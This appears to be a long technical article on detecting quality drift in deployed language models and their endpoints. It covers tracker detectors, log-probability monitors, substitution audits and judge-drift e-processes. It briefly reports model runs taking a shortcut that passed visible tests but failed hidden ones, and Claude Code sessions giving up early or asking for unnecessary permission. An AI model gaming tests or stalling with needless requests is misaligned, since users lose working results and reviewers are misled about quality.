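There is now good evidence that people can become harder to please while a model stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of votes that both replies were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. That share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

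Changes in who was voting do not explain the rise. Among people who voted over at least a month (as far as their network addresses identify them), the rise was 1.90 points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but the data contain no prompt texts, so subtler changes in what people asked could account for some of it.

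A gradual rise in users' standards can't explain a jump in complaints within a day, like the one on August 29. A slow increase over months is much weaker evidence of a fault. Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift for each model by subtracting the monthly changes in pairs that did not include it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A provider could make a similar correction by comparing complaint rates between server pools in the same week, since users' standards should rise equally in both.

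That requires knowing which server produced the reply that someone complained about. OpenAI made this possible in October 2025, after complaints about its coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware. The Codex team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and modelled which request features were associated with users leaving. The evaluations showed slight problems on some older machines, the retention model gave this finding some support, and the team removed those machines. A second, independent kind of evidence is a useful safeguard when a search covers many groups.

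The team found no single large fault. A bug that made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline came from how people used the product. More sessions had grown so long that the software had to summarise and restart them, and performance in evaluations fell with each summary.

### Continuous evaluation and the 2026 incident

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, better tools for investigating user feedback, and continuous quality evaluations on its production systems. It said the production evaluations should catch problems such as the load-balancing error, which suggests that its earlier evaluations did not always follow the same route as users' requests.

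Continuous evaluation helps more when each result is labelled with the server that produced it. With 1,000 probe tasks a day and the same assumed fall in success, a pooled comparison would need less than a day of results if 16% of requests were misrouted. At 0.8%, it would need about eight months, far longer than the fault lasted. With server labels, 20 misrouted results would accumulate in two and a half days at that lower rate.

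The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 affected another kind of subgroup. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its evaluations. It restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, fixed the bug that deleted old reasoning on April 10, and removed the prompt line on April 20. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the problems.

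The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so splitting results by server or hardware would not have isolated it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed over 6,800 coding sessions. She found that cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day. One team's tasks may have changed over the same weeks, but engineers can compare a dated count with their release history. She placed the start of the decline around February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so her account doesn't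 fully match Anthropic's.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. In a gradual rollout, the provider has the label that was missing in these incidents. It knows which users have the change and can compare them with the rest in the same week. If a change lowered success from 0.80 to 0.77, the provider would need about 2,900 graded results from each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and somewhat more if many of the results came from the same users.

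## A public tracker that runs both kinds of test

Customers can't see a provider's server labels or rollout groups, but they can send a model the same tasks day after day. A few public trackers do this on everyone's behalf. One of them runs a Page–Hinkley detector alongside a comparison of two windows, and publishes the constants for both. On November 8, 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* listed 25 models from six providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The company that runs the site tests them through each provider's public API:

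| Suite | How often | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | every four hours | seven Python tasks, seven attempts each |
| Reasoning | daily | four working sessions of five or six turns |
| Tool use | daily | nine tasks in a sandboxed machine |
| Canary, for sudden collapses | hourly | two small fixed probes, two attempts each |

In most coding tasks, the model receives a small software project and a bug report written like a user's complaint, and must return a corrected file. The company then runs the project's tests, including some that the model never saw. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* illustrates the need for hidden tests with a task about duplicate payments. Eight of 18 runs took a shortcut that passed every visible test but would have stopped a customer from buying the same item twice.

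The company reduces the seven attempts at each coding task to their median, so one unlucky attempt can't move the score. The median also hides some real changes. If each attempt either passes or fails, and a model's chance of success on one attempt falls from 90% to 80%, the chance that the median attempt passes falls only from 99.7% to 96.7%. The median therefore drops by three percentage points when someone who sends each request once would lose ten. A separate measure of consistency, worth 10% of the coding score, probably captures a little of the missing decline.

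Faults that affect only a few requests barely change the tracker's scores. In its 2025 incident, Anthropic at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. At that rate, about two of a model's 294 daily coding attempts would be misrouted. Even if both failed on the same task, two failures in seven attempts can't change the median of a task the model otherwise passes.

### A lasting fall of five points

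The tracker runs three Page–Hinkley detectors on each model's daily median scores, one for each test suite. The site displays scores from 0 to 100, but the detectors use a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the tolerance is 0.01 and the threshold for coding and reasoning is 0.30. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm, and it restarts whenever the company changes the tests.

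Suppose a score falls by 0.05 and stays there. If the running mean stayed fixed, the detector's total would grow by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 a day and cross the 0.30 threshold on the eighth daily result (0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5). But the mean moves towards the new level, so the delay depends on how many results came before the fall. The next table leaves out random noise.

| Stable days before the fall | Alarm after a 5-point fall | Alarm after a 3-point fall |
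|---|---|---|
| 10 | day 16 | none |
| 30 | day 10 | day 27 |
| 100 | day 8 | day 18 |

With only ten stable days before a 3-point fall, the total peaks at about 0.12 and then declines. A detector that has just become able to raise alarms is therefore much weaker than one with months of results, and each change to the tests sends it back to that state.

AI Stupid Level tested its detector on simulated scores, running each combination of noise and fall in score 400 times. Each percentage is the share of falls it detected within 30 days, followed by the median delay.

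| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | one in about 180 days |

The eight-day delay in the quietest series agrees with the estimate of 7.5 days and suggests that the simulated detectors had already processed a couple of months of stable results. Noisier scores trigger both faster alarms and more false alarms, because chance has often already moved the running total partway to the threshold.

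The false-alarm rates are plausible. A standard approximation for CUSUM, which assumes a known baseline and independent days, gives one false alarm in about 7,700 days when the standard deviation is 3 points and one in about 170 days when it is 5 points. Estimating the mean from the data should make false alarms somewhat more frequent than the first figure implies. Real scores may also not be independent from day to day. If heavy traffic kept a model's scores low for several days at a time, the detector would raise more false alarms than either calculation predicts.

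### Seventy-five detectors at once

Twenty-five models with three detectors each make 75 detectors. If each detector raised a false alarm on average once every 4,400 days, or about 12 years, a team watching all 75 would get one about every two months. If each raised one every 180 days, the team would get 12 or 13 a month.

The actual false-alarm rate depends mostly on the noisiest models. In September 2026, AI Stupid Level measured a day-to-day standard deviation of 2.0 points for the median model on reasoning and 3.9 on tool use, where individual models ranged from 2.1 to 7.2. By the same approximation, a threshold of 0.30 would give a false alarm about every 670 days for a model with a standard deviation of 3.9 points and about every 50 days for one at 7.2, so one very noisy model would cause about as many false alarms as 13 typical ones. Part of that range may be due to chance, since each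 model's figure comes from about nine days of results.

For tool use, the company therefore raised the threshold to 0.50 and requires the total to stay above it for three daily runs in a row. In its simulations, this cut false alarms across all the models from about two a month to one every three or four months. In exchange, the detector catches a 3-point fall within 30 days less than half the time, and its median delay for a 5-point fall is 15 days. Scaling the threshold to each model's noise would probably work better than one rule for the whole suite, once there are enough results to estimate that noise.

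On November 8, all 75 detectors were able to raise an alarm and none had done so. According to AI Stupid Level, they had all been able to do so only since early October. The published false-alarm rates predict less than one false alarm in those five weeks, so the lack of alarms is consistent with those rates but barely tests them. It is also not strong evidence that all 25 models stayed the same, because the company says the detectors will miss lasting falls of about two points or less.

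### Six hours and 24 hours against a week

The hourly canary compares two windows, the last 6 hours and the last 24, with the seven days before. It uses Welch's t-test, which is a split-window statistic with a different standard error:

t = (reference mean − recent mean) / √(s²_ref / n_ref + s²_recent / n_recent)

Here s² is the variance of the results in a window and n is the number of results. The formula for two halves of a log pooled all the results to estimate one variance. Welch's test estimates a variance for each window, which suits a model that becomes erratic as it gets worse. Short windows need a higher alarm limit because a few results give a poor estimate of the variance. If each hour yields one score and the scores vary equally in both windows, the two-sided 1% limit is about 3.9 for the 6-hour window and 2.75 for the 24-hour one, compared with 2.58 for a normal distribution.

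Suppose a model's hourly score is always 100 and then drops to 50. After two hours, the mean of the 6-hour window has fallen by 17 points, but t is only 1.6 because a mixture of 100s and 50s has a large variance. After four hours t is 3.2, and after five it is 5.0, which exceeds the limit. This roughly matches the company's replay, in which it inserted 22 drops from 100 to 50 into its historical record and the canary detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

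Even with a perfect result on 22 trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 87%. The inserted fall was also very large, so the replay is weak evidence about how well the canary would detect a fall of 15 points.

An incident opens only if the p-value is low and the fall is at least 12 points. The canary runs two tests an hour on each of 25 models, or 1,200 a day. If the models never changed and significance were the only requirement, about six tests a day would wrongly indicate a fall. These false alarms would come in clusters because successive windows share most of their results.

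Requiring a minimum fall helps more when a model's scores are steadier. If the hourly scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a fall of only 3 points in the 24-hour mean is significant, but a 12-point fall is 11 standard errors, which chance will practically never produce. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a 12-point fall in the 24-hour mean is 3.7 standard errors, and the minimum cuts false alarms to about a tenth. The minimum doesn't help the 6-hour window in that case, because a fall there has to reach about 24 points to be significant. The slow detectors are meant to catch smaller lasting falls.

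The two windows can also give different results. If a model does 20 points worse for six hours and then recovers, the 6-hour mean falls by 20 points and the 24-hour mean by only 5. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that perceived drift is a product of the windows and need not reflect the process that generates the data. It adds that in practice nobody can verify most drift events, and an outsider testing a provider's API certainly can't.

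A canary incident can close even if the model hasn't recovered, because it closes when the gap between the latest 24 hours and the reference week narrows. After a lasting fall of 20 points, bad results gradually fill the reference week. Within about four days the gap drops below 12 points, although the model is still 20 points worse than before. This is the same fading signal that occurs when comparing two adjacent windows, so readers of the incident log need to check the scores to tell whether a model has recovered.

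### Alarms the company withdrew

Until September 13, 2026, the canary cut off models' answers at 500 tokens and opened an incident whenever the 24-hour mean fell by 10%, with no significance test. AI Stupid Level has withdrawn all 446 incidents this rule produced. It also withdrew 46 supposedly provider-wide incidents, which came from a series that mixed scores from all three suites, which use different scales. Such a series can jump just because a different suite supplied the latest score.

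Older code had more basic faults, according to *Claude Code analysis of the "AI Stupid meter" code base*, a review lmmx published in January 2026. Claude Code wrote the review, so it calls for some caution, but it quotes the lines it criticises. The quoted Page–Hinkley test added the latest deviation to the previous total and then subtracted the previous total, which left only the latest deviation, so evidence never accumulated. Another function based the p-value on the effect size alone, so any effect above 0.8 received p = 0.01, whether it came from five results or 500. The company has since replaced these rules.

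The company still keeps a looser record of change points for its own investigations. Every hour, a program compares the last 3, 5 and 10 coding runs with the same number of runs before them, using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results instead of their means. It records a change point if p < 0.05 and the score has moved by more than five points. A second rule records one if the confidence intervals don't overlap and the score has moved by more than eight points. With three results on each side, an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if all three new results are worse than all three old ones. The three-run comparison can therefore detect a change only through the second rule or an approximate p-value. The company doesn't publish these change points as findings, because a model that alternates between passing and failing one task can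 produce them.

### Interests, and other trackers

All the figures for the tracker's accuracy come from its operator, AI Stupid Level, which has a commercial interest in them. The company sells a router that sends each request to whichever model currently tests best. For new requests, the router ranks any model with an open alarm below every model without one, so a false alarm can move a customer's work to a worse model. The company also sells subscriptions and data, and in August 2026 it offered the whole site for sale in *Acquire AIStupidLevel.info*.

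AI Stupid Level says that no AI provider funds it, and that it keeps its task bank private because providers optimised against the tasks when they were public. Outsiders can rebuild the detector from the published constants, and customers can run the same tasks with their own API keys, but nobody outside the company can inspect the tasks for flaws. The company sells alerts, so it benefits when models seem to change. Its withdrawal of 492 incidents and its report that no current detector has fired are therefore somewhat more credible than a long list of detected declines would be.

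AgentStatus, another public tracker, compares each agent's latest results with its average over the past seven days and records a drift event when correctness, answer quality, response speed or time to first response is significantly worse. It recorded 1,540,508 events in 30 days, or about 36 a minute. The operator explains that one long regression can generate dozens or hundreds of records, so the total doesn't show how many regressions occurred or how many events were false alarms. AI Stupid Level's canary produces a far more useful count because it opens one incident and keeps it open until the gap closes.

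A tracker that calls only the API also can't detect faults in the product around a model, like those in Claude Code in spring 2026. Running the tasks through Claude Code itself would cover that layer, but full programming tasks are expensive to repeat. With 50 pass/fail tasks a day and a success rate near one half, detecting a 5-point fall with 80% power would take about a month of results on each side of the split, according to the formula for comparing two halves of a log. Repeating the same 50 tasks every day would shorten that somewhat.

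## Watching API endpoints through token probabilities

Even a tracker that runs full tasks every few hours can take weeks to detect a small, lasting drop in performance. A much cheaper kind of monitor only checks whether a model's outputs still follow the same distribution, without scoring any tasks.

Provider labels are a poor substitute for token probabilities. OpenAI's API has a field called `system_fingerprint`, meant to identify the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this field across six model names over two months. None of the names, even those pinned to a dated version, was stable enough to identify one configuration. A customer who sees the value change also can't tell from this whether the model's answers have changed.

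### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter monitor sends "x" and reads the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. An arbitrary letter works because fine-tuning and quantization typically change all of a model's weights, so the probabilities are likely to shift a little even on an unrelated prompt.

The probabilities also fluctuate while the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the result, as does the hardware that handles it. The monitor therefore averages each token's log probability over many responses and compares the averages from two periods:

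S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If a token is missing from one response, it gets the lowest value that the response lists. In this invented example, the API returns three tokens:

| Token | Mean before | Mean after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | −1.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| C | −3.0 | −3.8 | 0.8 |

S is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. Two-thirds of it comes from token C, whose probability fell from about 5% to about 2%. Every token has the same weight, so S can be large even when the model's most likely outputs have hardly changed.

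Since S averages absolute values, noise alone makes it greater than zero. To estimate how much, a permutation test pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original split did. This is a split-window comparison that estimates noise from reshuffled data instead of a formula.

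### The benchmark

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues altered each of five open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, in 58 ways. They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 512 examples, removed some weights, or added random noise to the weights. Each test compared ten rounds of output from the original model with ten from an altered one.

The results are AUC values. AUC here is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

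| Method | One round | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly rounds for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | one letter | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Wording of replies | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so the overall AUC doesn't clearly favour log probabilities over algebra questions, but log probabilities are about 2,400 times cheaper. They are also far more sensitive to some small changes. The wording test reached an AUC of 0.9 when about half the weights were removed and the algebra test when about one in 16 were, while log probabilities reached it with about one in 1,000 or fewer removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

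AUC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a monitor that runs every hour for months can use only the strictest ones. AUC is therefore a poor guide to how many changes such a monitor would catch.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 readings.

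They made the rule this strict because they had no independent record of real changes to check alarms against. The limit of 1.0 filters out small shifts. At that level, token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The limit of 12 standard deviations is meant to prevent false alarms on endpoints that are always erratic.

A limit of twelve standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds. The endpoints add up to 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly tests. A limit of three standard deviations would have flagged about 500 of them by chance, even if S followed a normal distribution. Successive tests also share 47 of their 48 responses, so 100 readings of S include only a few independent ones, and a standard deviation calculated from them can easily be too small.

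This reduces sensitivity. A single step of fine-tuning is detectable in the laboratory but would probably not move S by 1.0, and a slow change makes little difference from one day to the next. The live results therefore concern large, abrupt shifts.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the providers, an average of 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, compared with about six expected at the average rate.

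No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Managing without log probabilities

Most endpoints return only text, so a monitor has to infer the probabilities from the words. An early approach, *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary in large samples of text, including 2,000 fictional reviews from each of five OpenAI models.

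The Stability Monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 requests of a few tokens each. It converts the replies into lists of numbers and measures how much farther apart replies from different sets are than replies within the same set. It repeats this every few hours against a fixed baseline and combines the p-values into e-values, which are designed for repeated checking without a growing risk of false alarms. After an alarm, the latest replies become the new baseline.

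This monitor's one confirmed detection came in December 2025, when it flagged a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In November, nearly every round on another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, so the endpoint was too unstable to provide a normal state for comparison.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and other researchers, reduces the number of requests by using border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update lowers the raw score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the other token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. Without a tie, the model would give the same token almost every time at a low temperature,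 both before and after the update. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit at a tie and vanishes elsewhere.

Border inputs are surprisingly easy to find. The method sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each to build a reference, and samples each three times in every later round. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, its three samples will all match a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening for all five prompts in the same round is only about 0.1%.

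On altered versions of nine open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The best competing method that reads only text reached 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them: on January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

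### A changed model is not always a worse one

None of these monitors measures whether a system has become better or worse. The replacement at Together AI has about twice as many weights, so many customers may have received better answers. One of the 37 log-probability alarms, on an endpoint hosted by Chutes, came from a change in the tokens' text, with no change in their probabilities. The cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Even the benchmark's algebra test counted gains and losses alike, because it averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question.

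The effect of a serving change on capability varies widely. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran several models on five inference engines (the software that executes a model) and on a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on school math problems with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama, one of the engines. For Qwen3 30B, the best and worst scores on the same problems differed by only 0.09 percentage points.

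The direction of the change can also depend on the task. With the engine vLLM, the DeepSeek model's math score stayed at 78%, but its programming score rose from 20.6% to 25.1%. The programming benchmark is fairly small, so that gain may not carry over to other problems. In many cases new correct answers offset new errors, so the change in accuracy understated how many answers changed. The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 showed how easily people mistake changed behaviour for lost capability.

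*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in a model's output are associated with changes in its benchmark performance. It measured how far the output of seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models deviated from a trusted endpoint, both on average and in the worst of 20 long runs. Neither measure had much detectable association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But on Terminal-Bench, which gives agents long command-line tasks, versions with large worst-run deviations tended to have pass rates that fell as tasks relied more heavily on the model.

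With seven endpoints, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link with GPQA accuracy could easily have been missed. The Terminal-Bench result is tentative for the same reason, but plausible. If 2% of requests reach a badly configured server, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad reply, compared with 2% for a single question.

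### Honest hosts differ too

Legitimate differences between hosts also make it hard to tell whether one has replaced a model. Honest hosts set different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition, add default system prompts and store weights at different precisions, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL*, which looks for hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, therefore compares an endpoint with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one.

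They first find the single temperature at which the replies as a group look most typical of the advertised model. This absorbs much of the shift that a host's settings cause in every reply. Then they count the replies that still look very unusual. For each legitimate configuration, they calculate the count that replies from that configuration would exceed only 5% of the time, and they set the alarm limit at the highest of these counts.

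On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But the list of configurations has to be fairly complete. When they left out the repetition and presence penalties, they falsely flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Allowing for honest variation also makes a test less sensitive. Two older methods, recalibrated on the same configurations, never detected the main substitutes when these supplied 10% of 200 short replies.

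A drift monitor avoids part of this problem because it compares an endpoint with its own past, so settings the host keeps fixed don't affect the comparison. Changes to those settings can still trigger an alarm. Stability Monitor detected a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6, although it took 18 rounds. Filtering out every legitimate change would be a mistake when tracking capability, since the choice of inference engine lowered the DeepSeek model's math score by more than 16 points.

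### A cheap signal and a costly test

The obvious way to combine the two kinds of measurement is to run an expensive capability test when a cheap monitor raises an alert. Chauvin and colleagues suggest following up their monitor's alerts with more comprehensive investigations, and Leshin and colleagues call their monitor complementary to repeated task evaluations. Neither group tested the combination, so its advantages are inferred from prices and error rates.

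Under the formula for comparing two halves of a log, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 0.80 to 0.75 needs about 1,090 probe results from before the change and as many from after it. At $0.50 per probe task, each set costs about $545.

| Schedule | Probe cost in a year | False findings of drift |
|---|---|---|
| A new set every week | about $28,000 | about 2.6 a year |
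| One baseline, then a new set after each alarm | about $1,000 | about one in 23 years |

The second row assumes 0.86 alarms a year, the average rate in the live monitoring, and both rows use a 5% limit for each comparison. False findings become rarer only because the team makes fewer comparisons. This requires the team to have measured the baseline before the change and to collect the new results after the alarm.

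The team could also use a much lower alarm limit than 12 standard deviations. Chauvin and colleagues needed a strict limit because they couldn't check their alarms, but the team can check its own with the probe tasks, and a false alarm costs $545. If it were willing to spend $3,300 a year on false alarms, it could accept one every two months and would notice smaller changes.

The cheap monitor would still miss some losses, including those in the product around the model. It would also miss a change if the host recognised the one-letter request and answered it from an unchanged model. A fault like Claude's misrouting in August 2025, which at first affected 0.8% of requests, would affect an hourly request about once in five days, too rarely to move a 24-hour average much. Xie suggests monitoring users' corrections and the consistency of retrieved documents, which can reveal faults outside the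 model and could also trigger the probe tasks. It also seems prudent to run the probe tasks a few times a year even when there has been no alarm. At these prices, four extra sets would cost about $2,200.

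## A falling score that may be the judge's fault

Probe tasks can show whether a system has become worse only if the scoring is reliable. A program can test code or check a sum, but teams often use a judge model to score a summary or a reply to a customer. The judge usually runs behind an API too, and if its provider replaces it with a stricter version, scores fall even though the system's answers haven't changed. The team may then roll back a healthy release, or get so used to blaming the judge that it eventually ignores a real regression.

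In *Who Drifted*, a preprint from June 2026, Yitao Li proposes a way to tell whether a score fell because the system changed or because the judge did. When Li gave one judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, a stricter prompt, its average helpfulness score for the same answers fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Answers that the system cannot change

Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers, called anchors. During monitoring, after every fifth new item, a program draws one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The gap is the judge's score minus the human score. Only a change in the average gap matters, because a judge may always have been more generous than people are.

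The anchors are stored text with stored human scores, so a new prompt or a broken tool in the system can't affect them. If the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves, the judge must have changed, whether through a new model, prompt or setting. A steady gap doesn't show whether the system has changed, so a separate monitor has to track the scores of new answers.

### A game of fair bets

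The program checks the gap after every anchor, and an ordinary 5% test repeated that often would raise far too many false alarms. Li instead uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the program checks it. It works like someone betting that the judge has changed.

Suppose the judge has always scored anchors 0.10 above the human raters on average, and the bettor suspects that it has become harsher. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a bet b before seeing each new score. The score then multiplies the wealth by

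1 + b × (0.10 − gap)

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages 0.10, the bracket averages zero, and the expected wealth after the next anchor equals the current wealth. This holds for any allowed b, because the bettor must choose it in advance. Here b can't exceed 1.11, because a larger bet could make the wealth negative.

In this invented example, the bettor stakes 0.5 at first and doubles the stake once the scores begin to look harsh.

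| Anchor | Human score | Judge's score | Gap | Bet | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 2.30 |

Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the error rate at a given level of wealth. If the game is fair, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, suppose the wealth had a 15% chance of ever reaching 10. A bettor who stopped on reaching 10 would then hold at least 1.5 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1. So the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, however long the game lasts. The wealth of 2.30 in the table is weak evidence that the judge changed, since an unchanged judge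 has up to a 43% chance of reaching it at some point. Five more scores like the last two would take the wealth past 10.

Li first rescales the gaps to lie between 0 and 1, which only changes the units of b. The size of each bet is roughly the average past deviation from the baseline divided by the average squared deviation, so bets grow as evidence builds up. Each scoring criterion has two bettors, one betting on a harsher judge and the other on a more lenient one. Five criteria therefore need ten bettors, and each must reach a wealth of 100 to raise an alarm, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 10%.

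This method needs only the average gap before the change and limits on how large a gap can be, whereas CUSUM needs the size of the change and the distribution of the gaps. Drawing anchors at random also protects the method from correlated results, because each draw is independent of the others, however the users' tasks are grouped. The monitor on new answers lacks that protection. If failures cluster, one failure makes the next more likely, and a bettor can profit from that even though nothing has changed.

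### Three detectors on the same streams

Li compared the e-process with two older methods on the same sequences of anchor scores. The anchors came from two public collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items each, and the judge changed after item 300 in every stream.

The lenient change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The harsh change used the stricter prompt. A simulated change lowered every score by 0.25, with some added noise. The table gives the share of streams in which each method detected the change, followed by the median delay in items.

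| Data and method | False alarms, unchanged judge | Lenient | Harsh | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 | 83%, 50 |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 | 100%, 165 |
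| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 | 100%, 140 |

The rolling z-test appears to detect changes quickly, but it raises so many false alarms that its warnings are almost useless. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm in all 60 streams with a changed judge, but in 16 of them the alarm came before the change and so doesn't count as a detection.

Li set the threshold for the Page–Hinkley test on 60 separate unchanged streams, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of streams. The test stayed within that limit but detected the lenient change on HelpSteer2 in only 8% of streams, about as often as it raised an alarm when nothing had changed. The e-process detected the change in 97%. The gap in detection is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3% and 8% false alarms is only two streams against five. A Page–Hinkley test with a smaller tolerance might have done better on such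 a small shift.

The comparison also favors the e-process in one respect. The judge changed after only 60 anchor scores, so the e-process had little time to lose value beforehand.

The e-process is still slow to detect a change, which is the tradeoff for its guarantee. A delay of 498 items is about 100 anchor scores. For an agent that completes 20 tasks a day, the delay would last almost four weeks, and during that time the team would be reading scores from a judge that had become more generous.

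### The guard window

The anchors show whether the judge has changed, but a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers and can set off the system monitor. The order of the two alarms then matters. Li's rule waits for a fixed number of items after a system alarm, called the guard window, before giving one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within the guard window after it, or if it comes alone.
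- "System" if the system monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

In one HelpSteer2 stream with the harsh judge, the anchor alarm came at item 735 and the system alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was "judge". If the system alarm had come at item 400 with a window of 300, the window would have ended at item 700, before the anchor alarm, and the verdict would wrongly have been "system".

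The lenient change produced a "judge" verdict in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of 60 TL;DR streams, and never a "system" verdict. The 60 HelpSteer2 verdicts probably include two from alarms that came before the change, since the detection rate in the comparison was 97%. This was an easy test of attribution, because the system monitor responds only to falling scores and a lenient judge mostly raises them.

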